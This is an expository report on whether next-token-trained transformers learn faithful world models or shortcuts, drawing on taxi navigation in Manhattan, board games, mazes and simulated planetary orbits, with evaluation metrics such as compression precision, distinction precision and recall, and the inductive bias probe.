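# When next-token training produces faithful world models and when it produces shortcuts

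## World models, shortcuts and why next-token accuracy cannot tell them apart

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a sequence. Companies train large ones on text, and researchers train smaller ones on game records, street directions or the positions of planets. The trained model often predicts the next item correctly almost every time, but it may still lack a consistent picture of whatever produced the sequences, such as the board, the city or the solar system. Most of the literature calls such a picture a "world model". Its absence shows when the model is used for a task slightly different from its training. For example, a model that has learned a scrambled map of a city can give good directions until a road closes.

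### Tokens, transformers and training

A token is one item in a sequence, such as a word or part of a word in text, a chess move, a turn at a street corner or a coordinate rounded into a bin. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, define next-token training as learning the distribution p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The training program feeds in a real sequence, looks up the probability q that the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise q. The loss is the average of −log q over all positions and has no term for a board or a map. A correct token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one given a probability near zero adds a lot.

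Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as adding two updates to the running vector at every position. An attention module brings in information from other positions (in a next-token model, only earlier ones), and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and the model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last of them. The whole history is therefore available at every step, but the architecture has no built-in representation of the current position on the board, so a model has one only if it learned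 it during training.

Next-token training can lead a model to represent the board even where the board doesn't matter for the very next move. Rofin and colleagues trace three routes by which the training signal reaches the activations at a given position. The first is through the prediction made at that position. The second, "pre-caching", is through later positions, whose attention reads the earlier activations. The third, "circuit sharing", exists because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a feature learned where it is useful also appears where it is not. Pre-caching and circuit sharing can both produce features that are irrelevant to the immediate next token. All else being equal, Rofin and colleagues expect a model to represent such features less well because they lack the direct signal.

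### States, world models and shortcuts

The state of a domain is everything about the present that affects what can follow. In a board game, it is the position and whose turn it is, but not the order of the moves that led there, so many histories can lead to the same state. A finite automaton is a world with finitely many states, a starting state, and a fixed rule δ(q, a) that gives the state reached from state q by token a. Illegal tokens lead to a reject state, which no later token can leave. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this format in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* because it covers board games, navigation and simple logic puzzles.

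In robotics, video generation and reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a simulator that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, as the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes. Here the term has a narrower meaning, the states of a domain and the rules for moving between them that a trained model has learned. A faithful world model treats histories that lead to the same state alike and distinguishes different states. It does so even out of distribution, on sequences that are unlike the training data but legal in the same world. A shortcut is a rule that predicts well on the training distribution without tracking the state, and fails elsewhere.

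Theorists also use "shortcut" in a more benign sense. A parallel shortcut is a computation that reaches the correct state in fewer steps than the sequence has. For example, the position on an endless line after a hundred steps is the number of steps right minus the number of steps left, and a network can count both at once instead of updating the position a hundred times. A parallel shortcut may be exact, in which case it doesn't make the model less faithful.

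Researchers disagree about where to look for a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) look inside the network. They see no use in saying that a program models tic-tac-toe if it predicts boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. Their definition requires a simple map from the activations to the state of the world, and it includes conditions to rule out trivial cases, such as inputs from which the state was already easy to read. Vafa and colleagues judge only the sequences that a model accepts, so a complete and correct lookup table would pass. The disagreement matters in practice mainly for very small worlds, because for most others the table would be far too large to store. Li and colleagues also think many networks may combine a partial world model with assorted heuristics.

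### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property of the world, such as the contents of one square, from a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear and takes a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe does well on new sequences, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes the concern that a complex probe may find features the network doesn't rely on. Barez and colleagues extend this warning to probes in general, since activations can contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. A powerful probe can also compute the property itself. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, an essay on the evidence from Othello, explains that if the activations were only a compressed copy of the move list, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe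 could learn to work out the board from the moves. One common safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how far accuracy on the real labels exceeds that baseline.

The next step is to intervene, which means changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as it should. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When the experimenters held that neuron at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at one, it produced positive text. For a board game, researchers can overwrite the activations so that they encode a different position, then check whether the predicted moves become the legal moves of that position. Interventions can also mislead, as Barez and colleagues explain. The output may stay the same because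 the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, or it may change because the intervention disturbed several features at once. A successful intervention is good evidence that a representation influences the output, but much weaker evidence about how the whole computation works.

### Exactly right and nearly right

Probes and interventions would be unnecessary if predictions alone could settle the matter, and in one precise sense they can. Vafa and colleagues say that a model recovers an automaton if, after every legal history, the sequences it can generate are exactly the ones that the automaton allows from there. "Can generate" means with positive probability. (Neural networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the authors set a small threshold, such as 0.01.) They prove that recovery is equivalent to a condition on single tokens. For every legal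 history s, leading to state q, and for every token a, the model's probability m must satisfy

m(a | s) > 0 if and only if δ(q, a) is not the reject state.

The condition is that the model's next-token support, the set of tokens it gives positive probability, is correct after every history. A sequence is legal exactly when each token is legal after the tokens before it, so a model that meets this condition can generate every legal sequence and no illegal ones. Conversely, a single token is a sequence of length one, so a model that gets all sequences right also gets single tokens right.

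The theorem requires the model to identify the full set of legal tokens after every history, without error. The next-token test, which earlier work on chess and Othello relied on, measures how often the model's most probable next token is legal across many histories. It checks only one token per history and averages over a sample, so a high score does not show that the theorem's condition holds.

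Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show that a model can almost always predict legal moves without tracking the board. Two players drop disks into seven columns of n rows each, and play continues until the board is full, after 7n moves, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is the number of disks in each column. A model that always gives each column probability 1/7 contains no information about the board. With n = 1,000, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, which makes 1,001⁷ possible states. No column is full in 1,000⁷ of them, and (1,000/1,001)⁷ is about 0.993, so every move the model predicts is legal in more than 99% of states.

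On a board of six rows, the same calculation gives (6/7)⁷, or 34%. The blind model is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the shape of the board. The model's failure to track the board shows up over a whole game. To play 7,000 legal moves, it would have to choose each column exactly 1,000 times by chance, which has a probability of roughly one in a hundred billion.

This is possible because different states can share nearly all of their continuations. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about automata, guarantees that for any two distinct states of a minimal automaton (one with no redundant states), some sequence of tokens is legal from one and illegal from the other, but that sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues show two boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that separates them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of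 29 moves fail to separate them. A test that looks one move ahead cannot distinguish these boards, however many histories it samples. Their compression and distinction scores therefore compare longer continuations.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) offers a serious theoretical counterargument, which gives reason to expect long-range structure from next-token training. It studies recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a memory forward. If some small program could tell the model's next k tokens from real ones, for instance by catching illegal moves, a somewhat larger model could build in that checker and lower its loss. So once a modest increase in size no longer lowers the minimum loss by a meaningful amount, no such checker exists. The required model size grows only polynomially with k and does not depend on the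 length of the document. But the guarantee assumes that training reaches the minimum, and it holds only on average over histories drawn from the training distribution. It can therefore hold even if the model fails on histories that are rare or absent in the data.

How much the next token reveals also depends heavily on the world. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) considered a learner that receives, at every step, the full list of symbols that can still lead to a valid string. For some simple rules a single example is then enough, because each list shows whether the rule fixes that symbol. But they also pad automata so that both symbols, 0 and 1, are allowed at every step until the last, where the label for 0 reveals what the learner needed. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm,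 neural or otherwise, can learn all such automata. This worst-case result does not make Othello or a street grid hard to learn, but it shows that a world can have plenty of hidden structure and almost uninformative next-token labels.

### States that share their legal moves

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the smallest useful example. A marker stands on a line of five positions. The tokens are "left", "stay" and "right"; "left" is illegal at position 1 and "right" at position 5.

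| Position | Legal next moves | Steps left before an illegal one | Steps right before an illegal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | left, stay, right | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | left, stay, right | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | left, stay, right | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | left, stay | 4 | 0 |

The five states have only three different sets of legal moves. Next-token coarsening groups states that allow the same next tokens, which here gives {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}. Positions 2 and 3 differ only in what can happen later, since moving left twice is legal from 3 but not from 2.

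The three groups determine which moves are legal now, but not always which will be legal after the next move. A step right from the middle group may or may not bring the marker to the right end, depending on its exact position. A model with exactly correct support after every history must therefore use finer information somewhere in its computation, as the equivalence theorem implies. But a transformer can access the whole history at each step and need not carry its previous answer forward, so its last layers could hold little more than "at the left end", "at the right end" or "neither". Vafa, Chang and colleagues propose that models adapted to new tasks often generalise by groups like these instead of by the true state.

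The next-token test cannot distinguish world models from shortcuts here. All five kinds of network trained on the line chose a legal move 100% of the time, but a model that always answered "stay" would too, because staying is legal everywhere. "Stay" is also the best fixed guess, since it makes up 5 of every 13 tokens in long random walks on this line, compared with 4 each for left and right.

### Why the evidence comes from games and simulations

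Testing whether a model separates position 2 from position 3 requires knowing which histories lead to each. Nobody can supply this for ordinary text. For a game, a few lines of code can replay the moves and return the exact state. This let researchers turn an argument about what "understanding" means into a series of measurements, in which they compare the exact state with the model's predictions, the output of a probe, or the effect of an intervention.

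The experimenter's choice of data matters as much. Records of strong chess players contain almost no terrible moves and no illegal ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) points out that next-token training on such games therefore gives the model no way to distinguish a legal blunder from an illegal move. Uniformly random legal play keeps the rules but removes the strategic patterns, so the benchmark *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses it to test whether a model can reconstruct the exact position from a list of moves. The same paper notes that many smaller test worlds are so tiny or regular that a large model can memorise much of them or exploit their regularities. A high score may then be weak evidence that the model tracks the state.

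## Street navigation: taxi routes in Manhattan

City streets are a convenient test world because anyone can check claims about them against a map. Vafa and colleagues used Manhattan for their main experiment. They took taxi trips from January to March 2014, released by the city's Taxi & Limousine Commission, and matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest intersection. Their network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each "street" links one intersection to the next and is labelled with one of eight compass directions.

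A training sequence gives the origin, the destination, one direction per step and a token that ends the trip. The taxi records contain only the end points, so the routes were constructed in three ways. "Shortest paths" takes the shortest route by distance. "Noisy shortest paths" adds random amounts to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and takes the shortest route under each of 50 draws. "Random walks" does not use the taxi trips. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes between 3 and 100 random legal steps, and the destination is where it stops.

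| Training set | Sequences | Tokens | Model analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million parameters |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters |

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers of both sizes on each set and analysed whichever predicted unseen routes better, so the models they compare differ in size and amount of training data as well as in the kind of data. No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and test data. On new pairs, the models produce a legal route to the destination 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-paths model finds the true shortest route in 97% of cases, so it would plan ordinary trips well.

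### The Myhill–Nerode theorem and the scores built on it

To see whether a map underlies these routes, Vafa and colleagues needed a way to test for states using sequences alone, which the Myhill–Nerode theorem provides. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences exactly when this relation sorts all histories into finitely many classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. A state is therefore a set of histories with the same legal continuations. In the taxi data, each state is a pair of current intersection and destination, because the end token is legal only at the destination, and there are about 21 million such states.

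For two different states, the Myhill–Nerode interior is the set of sequences that are legal from both. The boundary is the set of shortest sequences that distinguish the states. Each is legal from only one of them, but removing its last token leaves a sequence that is legal from both. In the example grid below, the streets are one-way and run only east or south, and the trip goes from corner 1 to corner 6.

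```
1 → 2 → 3
↓   ↓   ↓
4 → 5 → 6
```

The routes "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to corner 5. No street leads south from there, and the only way to finish is "east, end". Suppose a model gives "east" a probability of 0.995 and "south" 0.005 after the first route, and 0.97 and 0.03 after the second. The model passes the next-token test because its most probable turn is right both times. But with a threshold of 0.01, it accepts "south" only after the second route, so it fails to treat two routes to the same corner alike.

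To measure compression precision, the researchers pick a state and two routes to it, then compare the continuations that the model accepts after each. Because both routes lead to the same state, the same continuations are valid after each, and any difference is an error. The pair scores 1 if the model's continuations agree and 0 if they don't.

Corners 1 and 2 are different states, but both allow "east" and "south", so no single turn distinguishes them. Their interior has four sequences: "east", "south", "east, south" and "south, east". The boundary of corner 1 against corner 2 has three: "east, east", "east, south, east" and "south, east, east". The last step of each would take a car that started at corner 2 off the eastern edge of the grid.

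Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, by accepting a sequence after the history that leads to one state and rejecting it after the history that leads to the other. Distinction precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct. Suppose a model accepts "east, east" and "south, south" at corner 1, rejects both at corner 2, and otherwise treats the corners alike. It has found one of three true boundary sequences, for a recall of 1/3. One of its own two boundary sequences is right, for a precision of 1/2. In symbols, for histories s₁ and s₂ leading to states q₁ and q₂,

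recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ Dₘ| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |Bₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ D| / |Bₘ(s₁, s₂)|

where B is the true boundary, Bₘ is the model's, D is the set of sequences truly legal from q₁ but not q₂, and Dₘ is the set that the model accepts after s₁ but not s₂. Long interiors can't inflate these scores. The blind Connect-4 model has a recall of zero for every pair of boards, however tall the columns.

### Accurate turns, inconsistent continuations

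A 100-step route has too many continuations to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues estimate the scores. For compression, they walk backwards at random from an intersection to get two routes of equal length that end there. They then sample 30 continuations from the model after one route and check whether the model gives every token in them a probability above the 0.01 threshold after the other route. For distinction, they compute the true boundary up to five turns ahead. They also train a linear probe to read the current intersection from the last layer.

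| Model | Next-token test | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

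All three models do extremely well on the next-token test and the probe, though the next-token scores are rounded and no trained model was perfect. On the compression test, the two models trained on shortest routes fail for at least 90% of states, and the random-walk model fails for half. The same tests show similar gaps in a model trained on Othello championship games and in language models given seating puzzles.

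The shortest-paths model's low distinction scores could partly reflect its training data, which contain no detours. Even an ideal predictor of those data would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the best route. It would therefore reject many legal sequences and score badly on recall, even if it had a perfect map. Compression is a fairer test because the best remaining route depends only on the car's location and destination. But the backward walks can produce histories unlike any shortest route, even though Vafa and colleagues keep only those in which the model gives every turn a probability above the threshold.

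That explanation doesn't apply to the random-walk model. Every legal turn occurs in its data, and an ideal predictor would give identical probabilities after two equally long routes to the same corner with the same destination. But the compression test is very strict. With 30 continuations of 50 turns each, it makes 1,500 comparisons per pair of routes, and a single disagreement fails the pair. A model with inconsistent predictions in one comparison in 2,000, independently each time, would fail about half of all pairs. The random-walk model scores 100% when the test covers only one turn ahead, and 50% with full continuations. So the 50% score shows that small inconsistencies are common over long routes, and doesn't mean that half of the map is missing.

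The threshold matters too. Vafa and colleagues reran the test on the random-walk model with several values, using a smaller sample:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a very low threshold, the model accepts nearly every token after every history, so compression looks perfect but the model no longer separates different states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the models coherent, which is true if coherent means scoring near 1 on all three metrics. Still, at a threshold of 0.0001, the random-walk model comes much closer than the headline figure suggests. The shortest-paths model's recall never rises above 0.29. Results are similar if, instead of using a fixed threshold, the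 model accepts the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 99.9%. Compression is then 0.73 for random walks and 0.31 for shortest paths.

In the shortest-paths model, compression is worse at intersections with more two-way streets, which may help explain why compression is so poor overall.

### Drawing the map

The study's best-known result is a picture of the street map implied by a model's routes. To make it, Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 pairs of origin and destination and had the model generate a route for each. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections in place and follows each route step by step. When a step matches a real street, the algorithm draws that street. When the model takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds a false street to whichever nearby intersection lets the rest of the route run longest before another false street is needed. An intersection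 can have only one outgoing street per compass direction and, in the main version, at most four streets in all. No street can span more than half a mile. The algorithm abandons any route that can't fit these limits.

The random-walk model's map contains streets labelled northwest that run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The algorithm failed on 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. These trips were harder than the usual test trips because the researchers drew the end points evenly from the whole city. About a fifth of the random-walk model's routes were illegal.

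Even if the model had learned the correct map, occasional random errors in its routes might make the map drawn from them look wrong. To test this, the researchers corrupted legal routes at the model's own error rate by giving one step a random wrong direction. The map drawn from these routes stayed much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are not random mislabellings.

However, the control does not rule out that the model has an accurate map but loses track of its position. In the control, the rest of a corrupted route is still correct after a single wrong label, so the algorithm can repair it with one false street. A model that lost track of its position would instead produce a long run of turns that make sense somewhere else in the city. The algorithm would have to turn these into false streets, and the drawing would be scrambled even though the model's map was accurate.

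*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) analysed the internal mechanisms of the random-walk model and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan, although the map drawn from the model's outputs looked "more like spaghetti". The paper distinguishes between representing the environment, tracking one's situation within it, and using both to choose an action. It argues that neither good behaviour nor an accurate internal representation is enough on its own to settle whether a model has a world model. Under this report's definition, the random-walk model still isn't a faithful world model, because it doesn't treat histories that lead to the same state alike. But the paper's findings give some reason to think this is because the model uses its map inconsistently, and the outputs alone can't show whether the fault is in the map or in how the model uses it.

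### Detours

A scrambled map matters if the driver has to leave the planned route. Vafa and colleagues had each model generate a route one turn at a time, and at each turn, with some fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a different one. In a random detour, the replacement was a randomly chosen legal turn. In an adversarial detour, it was the legal turn the model ranked lowest. They ensured that a route to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

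| Training set | Kind of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
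| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

In the 1% column, a single detour seems to have usually been enough to make a route invalid. Routes in the shortest-paths data average about 41 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two thirds would meet no detour. About the same share of the model's routes stayed valid.

The random-walk model can handle a detour at every second turn, but its training data consist of little else, so the test stays much closer to that data. For the shortest-paths model, any forced turn off the best route creates a history that no training example resembles. The detour test is therefore good evidence that the shortest-paths model relies on a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the random-walk model has a faithful map.

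### Changing the training objective

Several groups have asked whether next-token training causes the problem and have tried to fix it by changing the objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt on the random-walk data. It starts from the premise that ordinary training does not push a transformer to keep a compact summary of the current state, because the transformer can always attend to earlier tokens.

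Next-latent prediction adds such pressure. The vector that the transformer's last layer outputs at each position is called the hidden state. During training, a small extra network receives only this vector and the token that actually came next, and has to predict the transformer's next hidden state. The full loss is

L = L(next token) + λ₁ L(next hidden state) + λ₂ L(agreement)

The middle term is the error in the predicted vector. The agreement term compares the token probabilities computed from the predicted vector with those computed from the real one. After training, the transformer can generate text as usual without the extra network.

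Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model predicts both the next token and the next hidden state perfectly, its hidden state contains everything in the history that is relevant to future tokens. The hidden state gives the probabilities of the next token. Once that token is known, the extra network gives the next hidden state, which gives the probabilities of the token after it, and so on to the end of the sequence, without using the history again. But the hidden state can also contain unnecessary information; even a vector that stored the entire route would satisfy the theorem. So the theorem doesn't imply that two routes to the same corner lead to the same hidden state, and that has to be tested experimentally.

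Teoh and colleagues trained four models on the random walks. One used plain next-token prediction and another used next-latent prediction. The third used multi-token prediction, in which the model also predicts several later tokens from the current position, and the fourth used a joint version that predicts each later token given the ones in between. All except the next-token model predicted eight steps further ahead. "Detours" is the share of routes that were valid when random turns replaced the model's choice 75% of the time.

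| Objective | Next-token test | Valid routes | Compression | Detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Next-latent prediction has the best compression score, and the false streets on its reconstructed map are sparse and mostly local. Its hidden states also effectively occupy fewer dimensions, about 53 compared with 160 under plain next-token training.

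The row for the plain next-token model may be the most informative. This model scores 0.65 on compression and 85% with detours, while the original random-walk model scored 0.50 and 74%. It also has only 88 million parameters, against 1.5 billion. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes over the data because performance had not levelled off after one. They also found that depth helped a great deal, and their models have 48 layers of modest width. They limited the test to trips of at most 50 steps by the shortest route, so that failures of long-range planning would not be counted as errors in the map, which probably made the test easier. Even so, some of the incoherence that Vafa and colleagues found on random walks may have come from stopping training too early.

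The table also weakens the link between compression scores and performance on detours. In the original study, the model with the best compression score also handled detours best. In the table, joint multi-token prediction has half the compression score of plain next-token training but handles detours slightly better.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, worked with the shortest-paths data and explain why predicting further ahead could both help and do harm. If two histories lead to the same token several steps later, multi-token training pulls their internal representations together, which is what compression requires. But the pull depends only on where the histories end up, not how they get there. They show this with a tiny linear model and two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Trained to predict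 one step ahead, the model learns only the steps it has seen. Because C and D both lead to E, training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthens the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data.

A weaker form of the same effect occurs in transformers trained on a simulated street network of 100 nodes. Predicting four tokens instead of one raised the probability of an illegal step towards a shared future from about 0.002% to 0.013%, and lowered the total probability of legal steps from 99.8% to 98.9%. To counter this, Zhong and colleagues propose adding two terms to the loss. One pulls the representation that predicts a later token towards the model's hidden state after reading the real steps in between, and the other pulls it towards the model's vector for the token itself. With four predicted tokens, these terms cut the probability of such an illegal step to about 0.008%.

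On the Manhattan data, the repair barely changed the scores. Compression rose from 0.108 with plain next-token training to 0.143 with eight predicted tokens and the extra terms, and the share of routes that remained valid at a 1% detour rate rose from 69% to 73%. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. Even after 30 training passes, the plain model scored about the same as the original shortest-paths model, so longer training doesn't fix this case. Training on random walks has helped far more than any new objective, although in the original comparison the random-walk model was also larger and had more data.

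### Mazes, where the map is in the prompt

Manhattan's street map is the same in every taxi sequence, so the model has to store it in its parameters. In related maze studies, each sequence begins with a new map, usually given as a list of every open connection between neighbouring cells in random order, followed by the start, the goal and the path. A model that solves new mazes has to build its representation of each maze from the input.

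In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues found that linear probes could reconstruct nearly the entire maze from the activations at the token that marks the start of the path. Yet the same models often produced paths that crossed walls. On new 6 × 6 mazes, the best model reached the goal 99% of the time, but only 84% of its paths respected the walls. In mazes too, a model can evidently produce illegal paths even when the map can be decoded from its activations, though these probes could not show whether the model used the map.

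Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) carried out interventions in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two transformers of about 19 million parameters and found that attention modules in the first layer copy the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that follows it in the list. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, and looked for features that signal particular connections. One model had a single feature for each connection, while the other combined a feature for the connection with a general one for semicolons. This combination may explain why earlier attempts to edit mazes by changing activations along a probe's direction had failed.

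Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make a model's path go through the new opening. Switching off the feature for an existing connection worked less well. One of the models failed completely on written mazes with more connections than those in its training data, but when Spies and colleagues added a connection to its internal map instead, its path still changed correctly in 35% of cases. Its difficulty with the written mazes therefore lay at least partly in reading them. These experiments give direct evidence that an internal map affects the route, which the taxi scores do not.

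A model can also have a map but be unable to plan with it. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained models of 8 million parameters on 100,000 mazes each. Models trained on next-token prediction solved every 5 × 5 maze, but only 45% of 10 × 10 mazes and 21% of 20 × 20 mazes. Models trained to fill in a randomly sized hidden share of the sequence, both forwards and backwards, solved all mazes up to 20 × 20 and 94% of 30 × 30 mazes. These gap-filling models used a somewhat different architecture, on which next-token training did worse. Nolte and colleagues compared each path with the shortest one, both as a whole and token by token, so their results measure planning and do not show which models represented the walls accurately.

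*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four general language models, whose training goes well beyond next-token prediction on mazes: Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. All are small or low-cost by current standards. The test used 50 mazes of each size from 5 × 5 to 9 × 9. Telling the models to reason step by step made a large difference for most of them. On 5 × 5 mazes given as lists of connections, Claude-Haiku-4.5's score rose from 0% to 78%.

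In another test, the models answered four questions about distances in a maze, and the last question repeated the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini recomputed the answer, while Claude often referred back to its earlier analysis. Li, Zhu and colleagues take recomputation as a sign that models don't build up spatial knowledge. That inference seems weak, since a person with an accurate map might also measure the distance twice.

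The comparison between formats is more informative. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini solved 86% of 5 × 5 mazes given as lists of connections, but only 34% of those given as character grids of walls and open cells. At 7 × 7 the figures were 80% and 16%. Claude and DeepSeek showed the same pattern, while GPT-5-mini did about equally badly in both formats. This resembles a compression test that uses two descriptions of one maze instead of two routes to one corner, and most of the models failed it. But a model that can reason correctly about connections could still fail because it can't work them out from rows of characters.

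## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions without Newton's law

The positions of a planet over time are easy to record, but some of the quantities that explain them, such as mass and force, never appear in the record. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where it will be. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force,

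F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's mechanics also covers pendulums and cannonballs, about which Kepler's ellipses imply nothing. A sequence model could in principle predict orbits perfectly without the force law, so orbits are a good test of whether accurate prediction leads a model to the law behind its data.

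### Ten million simulated solar systems

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and between one and ten planets. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's, so every orbit is an exact ellipse. Each training sequence lists the x and y coordinates of each body in turn, then their coordinates one time step later, and so on for 1,000 observations. The time step is one week in half the sequences and six months in the other half, and the first token of each sequence indicates which.

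To turn continuous coordinates into tokens, the researchers cut each axis into 7,000 bins. Each axis runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so a bin is about two million kilometres wide. The full training set has 20 billion tokens, and the model is a transformer with 109 million parameters.

On solar systems it had not seen, the model reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation in the true values. Planets move little between observations, so even predicting that a planet stays where it was would score above 0.99. But the model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of this simple guess when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

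### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether these predictions rely on Newton's quantities by looking at how the model learns something new. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning method beats all others on average over every possible function, so each method must do better on some functions than on others. This tendency to favour some functions is the method's inductive bias, and it shows when the method has to generalise from a few examples. A model that has organised its knowledge around the true state should generalise according to that state.

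The simple form of the inductive bias probe is for worlds with finitely many states:

1. Toss a coin for every state to label it 0 or 1. All histories that lead to the state get its label.
2. Take a copy of the trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on 100 labelled histories.
3. Record the copy's predictions for histories outside those 100.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, then compare the predictions for pairs of histories.

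Many of the tested histories lead to states whose label the copy never saw, so there is no correct answer to score. The probe measures only which histories the copies treat alike:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Both scores are necessary because a model that always predicts 0 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between any states. Two different states get the same coin-toss label half the time, so even an ideal learner would score only about 1/2 on the second formula. Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They used the rescaled scores for Othello and for positions on a line, where the models also had weaknesses.

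Orbits have continuous states, so the labels become numbers and the general form measures how closely two predictions go together. For two inputs x and x′,

I(x, x′) = − min E[ ℓ( h(m(x)), m(x′) ) ]

where m is the model after fine-tuning on one of the datasets, E is the average over all the datasets, and ℓ measures error. The function h converts the prediction for x into a guess at the prediction for x′, and the minimum is over all the functions h that the experimenter allows. For orbits, h leaves the prediction unchanged and ℓ is the squared error, so I is just minus the average squared difference between the two predictions.

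That number is hard to interpret on its own, so the researchers also compute it for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same labels. They group pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and plot the trained model's average value for each group. If the model generalises as the oracle does, the points lie on the diagonal.

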